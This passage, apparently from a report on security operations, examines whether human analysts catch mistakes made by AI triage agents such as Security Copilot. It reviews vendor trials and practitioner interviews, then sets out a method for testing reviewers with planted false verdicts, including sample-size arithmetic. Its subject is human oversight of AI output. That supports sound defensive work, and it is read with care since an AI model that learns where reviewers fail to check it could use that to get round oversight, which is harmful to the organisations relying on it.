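Microsoft's other published studies of Security Copilot mostly measure whether people with the tool finish sooner and give better answers. An analyst can do both while accepting every mistake the tool makes, provided the tool is usually right, so these measures don't show whether reviewers catch mistakes. Vendors could still easily cite the studies as evidence that people and AI work well together.

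*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested 147 security professionals and 149 novices on tasks such as analysing an attacker's script and summarising an incident. Professionals with Copilot were 7% more accurate on multiple-choice questions and 23% faster at the same level of accuracy. Novices with Copilot were 35% more accurate.

Professionals' incident summaries also contained 49% more of the key facts that experts had listed. However, participants could copy Copilot's summary, and the language model that graded the summaries had no instruction to look for unsupported claims. A summary with seven correct facts and three invented ones could therefore get the same content score as one with only the seven correct facts, even though the invented facts are what matter for oversight.

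The same trial gives a reason not to rely on users' estimates of how much a tool helps. Novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only five minutes longer than they did. Some of this discrepancy arose because many people without Copilot seem to have given up early.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports a trial with 181 IT administrators in which those using Copilot were 35% more accurate and took 30% less time. Copilot users scored an average of 6.97 points out of 11, compared with 5.18 for those without it, so they still lost more than a third of the available points. The scores don't distinguish oversight failures, in which a user accepted a wrong answer from Copilot, from cases in which a user misread a correct one.

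*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) uses data from real SOCs and finds that organisations that adopted the tool resolved incidents in 30% less time on average. The researchers warn that other differences between the organisations could explain this. Even if the tool did cause the reduction, a team would also get faster if its analysts stopped checking the tool's work, so the result doesn't show whether they catch its mistakes.

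Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 87 core studies of AI for handling alerts and found that only a small subset had evidence from production use. That subset includes Microsoft's earlier Copilot trial, which they classified as vendor or preprint evidence.

### What practitioners report

SOC staff already worry about over-reliance. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Each practitioner was asked to rate five risks of using language models, including invented information and data leaks. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks.

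A few participants admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. The true number may be higher, since people may not want to tell a researcher that they skip checks. One SOC manager said that when a tool works well, people could skip one review and then another, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

Participants gave several reasons for over-reliance. They said junior analysts trust automated suggestions more than senior analysts do, and tired or rushed analysts use the model's answer as a shortcut. Some said people feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI tool. Others thought constant use weakens a person's ability to check independently.

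Bono's trial could not have detected that last effect, because each participant used the agent for only about an hour. Analysts who have worked with an agent for six months might miss more than 46% of its false negatives, or they might miss fewer because they have learned which kinds of email it gets wrong.

Most of the practitioners wanted language models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. This makes sense if missed attacks are the greater danger, but it relies on people catching the false positives. In the phishing trial, people missed about half of the false positives with or without the agent's verdict.

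These are opinions, and the interviewers themselves had included over-reliance in the list of risks. Thurner and colleagues call for an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model.

Two other papers from 2026 come closer to such an experiment. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a study with 40 participants, 15 of them practitioners, but leaves it to future work because of limited resources and the need for ethical approval. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) measured the accuracy of 24 people on simulated alerts, but its purpose was to compare explanation styles. Bono's trial therefore remains the most direct evidence here, although it tested an early version of one agent on one task.

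### How a SOC can test its own reviewers

An organisation can run a smaller version of the trial with its own analysts and correct some of the original's weaknesses, rather than relying on Microsoft's figures.

1. Choose one decision to test, such as whether a reported email is malicious. Treat false negatives and false positives as separate tests, because reviewers may be good at catching one and poor at the other.

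2. Collect cases with known answers. Closed incidents are a good source if two experienced people agree on the verdict independently. This matters because many real alerts have no clear answer. Of the seven malicious verdicts that analysts changed to harmless in the university study, Banstola and colleagues thought six could go either way.

3. Plant the mistakes. For some cases, replace the agent's correct verdict with the wrong one and attach an explanation in its usual style. Add some of the agent's real past mistakes too, since these may be harder to spot. A SOC without enough material could try *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), a set of synthetic business emails. Participants in that study called 25% of the phishing emails legitimate and 11% of the legitimate ones phishing, which gives a rough baseline.

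4. Use a copy of the queue. Links and attachments should be harmless, and a reviewer's decision shouldn't delete real mail or disable an account. Nobody should save feedback on a planted mistake to the agent's memory.

5. Hide the verdict and explanation for a random sample of cases. Keep the order the same as for the cases with a visible verdict, so that order can't explain the difference. No reviewer should see the same case twice.

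6. Record the three results in the table, separately for visible and hidden verdicts.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Planted mistakes that the reviewer corrects, divided by all planted mistakes | It shows how much protection the review adds |
| Wrongful rejections | Correct verdicts that the reviewer contradicts, divided by all correct verdicts | A reviewer who calls every email malicious would catch every false negative |
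| Time | Minutes from opening the case to recording a decision | A slow review may cost more than it saves |

The number of planted mistakes determines how precise the catch rate will be. For an expected catch rate *p* and a margin of error *d*, the number needed for a 95% interval is about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

If the SOC expects a catch rate of 80% and wants to know it to within 10 points, it needs about 62 planted mistakes (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01). A margin of 5 points requires about 246. If the true rate is nearer 50%, as it was for analysts in the trial who saw the verdict, a margin of 10 points requires about 97.

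A comparison of visible and hidden verdicts would need about 37 planted mistakes in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as large as the trial's 29 points. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% would take about 290 in each. A small SOC can therefore find out whether it has a serious problem, but probably not whether a minor change to the screen has helped.

If one cleared email in 20 has a planted mistake, 62 mistakes require 1,240 emails. At the trial's speeds, reviewing them would take about 37 hours with the verdict visible and 50 with it hidden. Ten analysts could cover both conditions in about nine hours each. Sharing the work is also better because 62 decisions by one person would reveal little about anyone else. The 10-point margin assumes that every decision is independent, but decisions by the same analyst tend to resemble each other, so the real margin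 will be somewhat wider.

The catch rate, wrongful rejections and review time can then replace the borrowed figures in the rule for deciding which actions need approval.

### What can distort the result

Reviewers who know that a test is under way will probably look harder than usual. They may open every link, for example, which would raise the catch rate above its normal level. A SOC can reduce this effect by telling staff that it runs occasional tests without announcing the dates. It should also promise not to use the results to discipline individuals, or analysts may start looking for planted cases instead of attacks.

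The number of planted mistakes has a similar effect. In the earlier example, about one in 37 cleared emails was malicious, so a test with one mistake in 20 has nearly twice that rate. Reviewers who keep finding mistakes learn to distrust the agent. In an experiment outside security, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) found that 39 of 46 participants relied mainly on their own judgement with one version of a model. When the researchers changed the balance of classes in the model, only seven did. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that people's reliance on an AI tool depends partly on the mix of cases.

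The gap can be much wider for other kinds of alert. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. If an agent there wrongly cleared a fifth of those, one alert in 50,000 would be a missed attack. An analyst who reviewed 150 alerts a day could work for more than a year without seeing one, and would probably be less watchful than someone who had found three planted mistakes in one afternoon.

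A more realistic test takes longer. At a rate of one mistake in 37 emails, planting 62 mistakes takes almost 2,300 emails and about 68 hours of review with the verdict visible. Alternatively, the SOC can plant a few mistakes in ordinary work each week and add up the results over several months. Someone must keep a list of the planted mistakes and correct each one as soon as the reviewer has decided, so that a false verdict doesn't end up in the SOC's records.

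The agent's real mistakes can also distort the scoring. Suppose the SOC saves time by filling the test with emails that the agent recently cleared, and assumes those verdicts are right. If 1 in 37 is wrong, 1,178 such emails contain about 32 real attacks. A reviewer who flags one of these attacks will appear to have rejected a correct verdict. A second person should therefore check every unplanted case where the reviewer disagreed with the agent.

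That second check won't find attacks that both the agent and the reviewer missed. If a hidden review of 300 cleared emails finds no attacks, the reviewer may have overlooked some. Even if the reviewer overlooked none, the true rate of attacks among cleared emails could still be up to about 1%, or 30 attacks a week in a weekly queue of 3,000 cleared emails.
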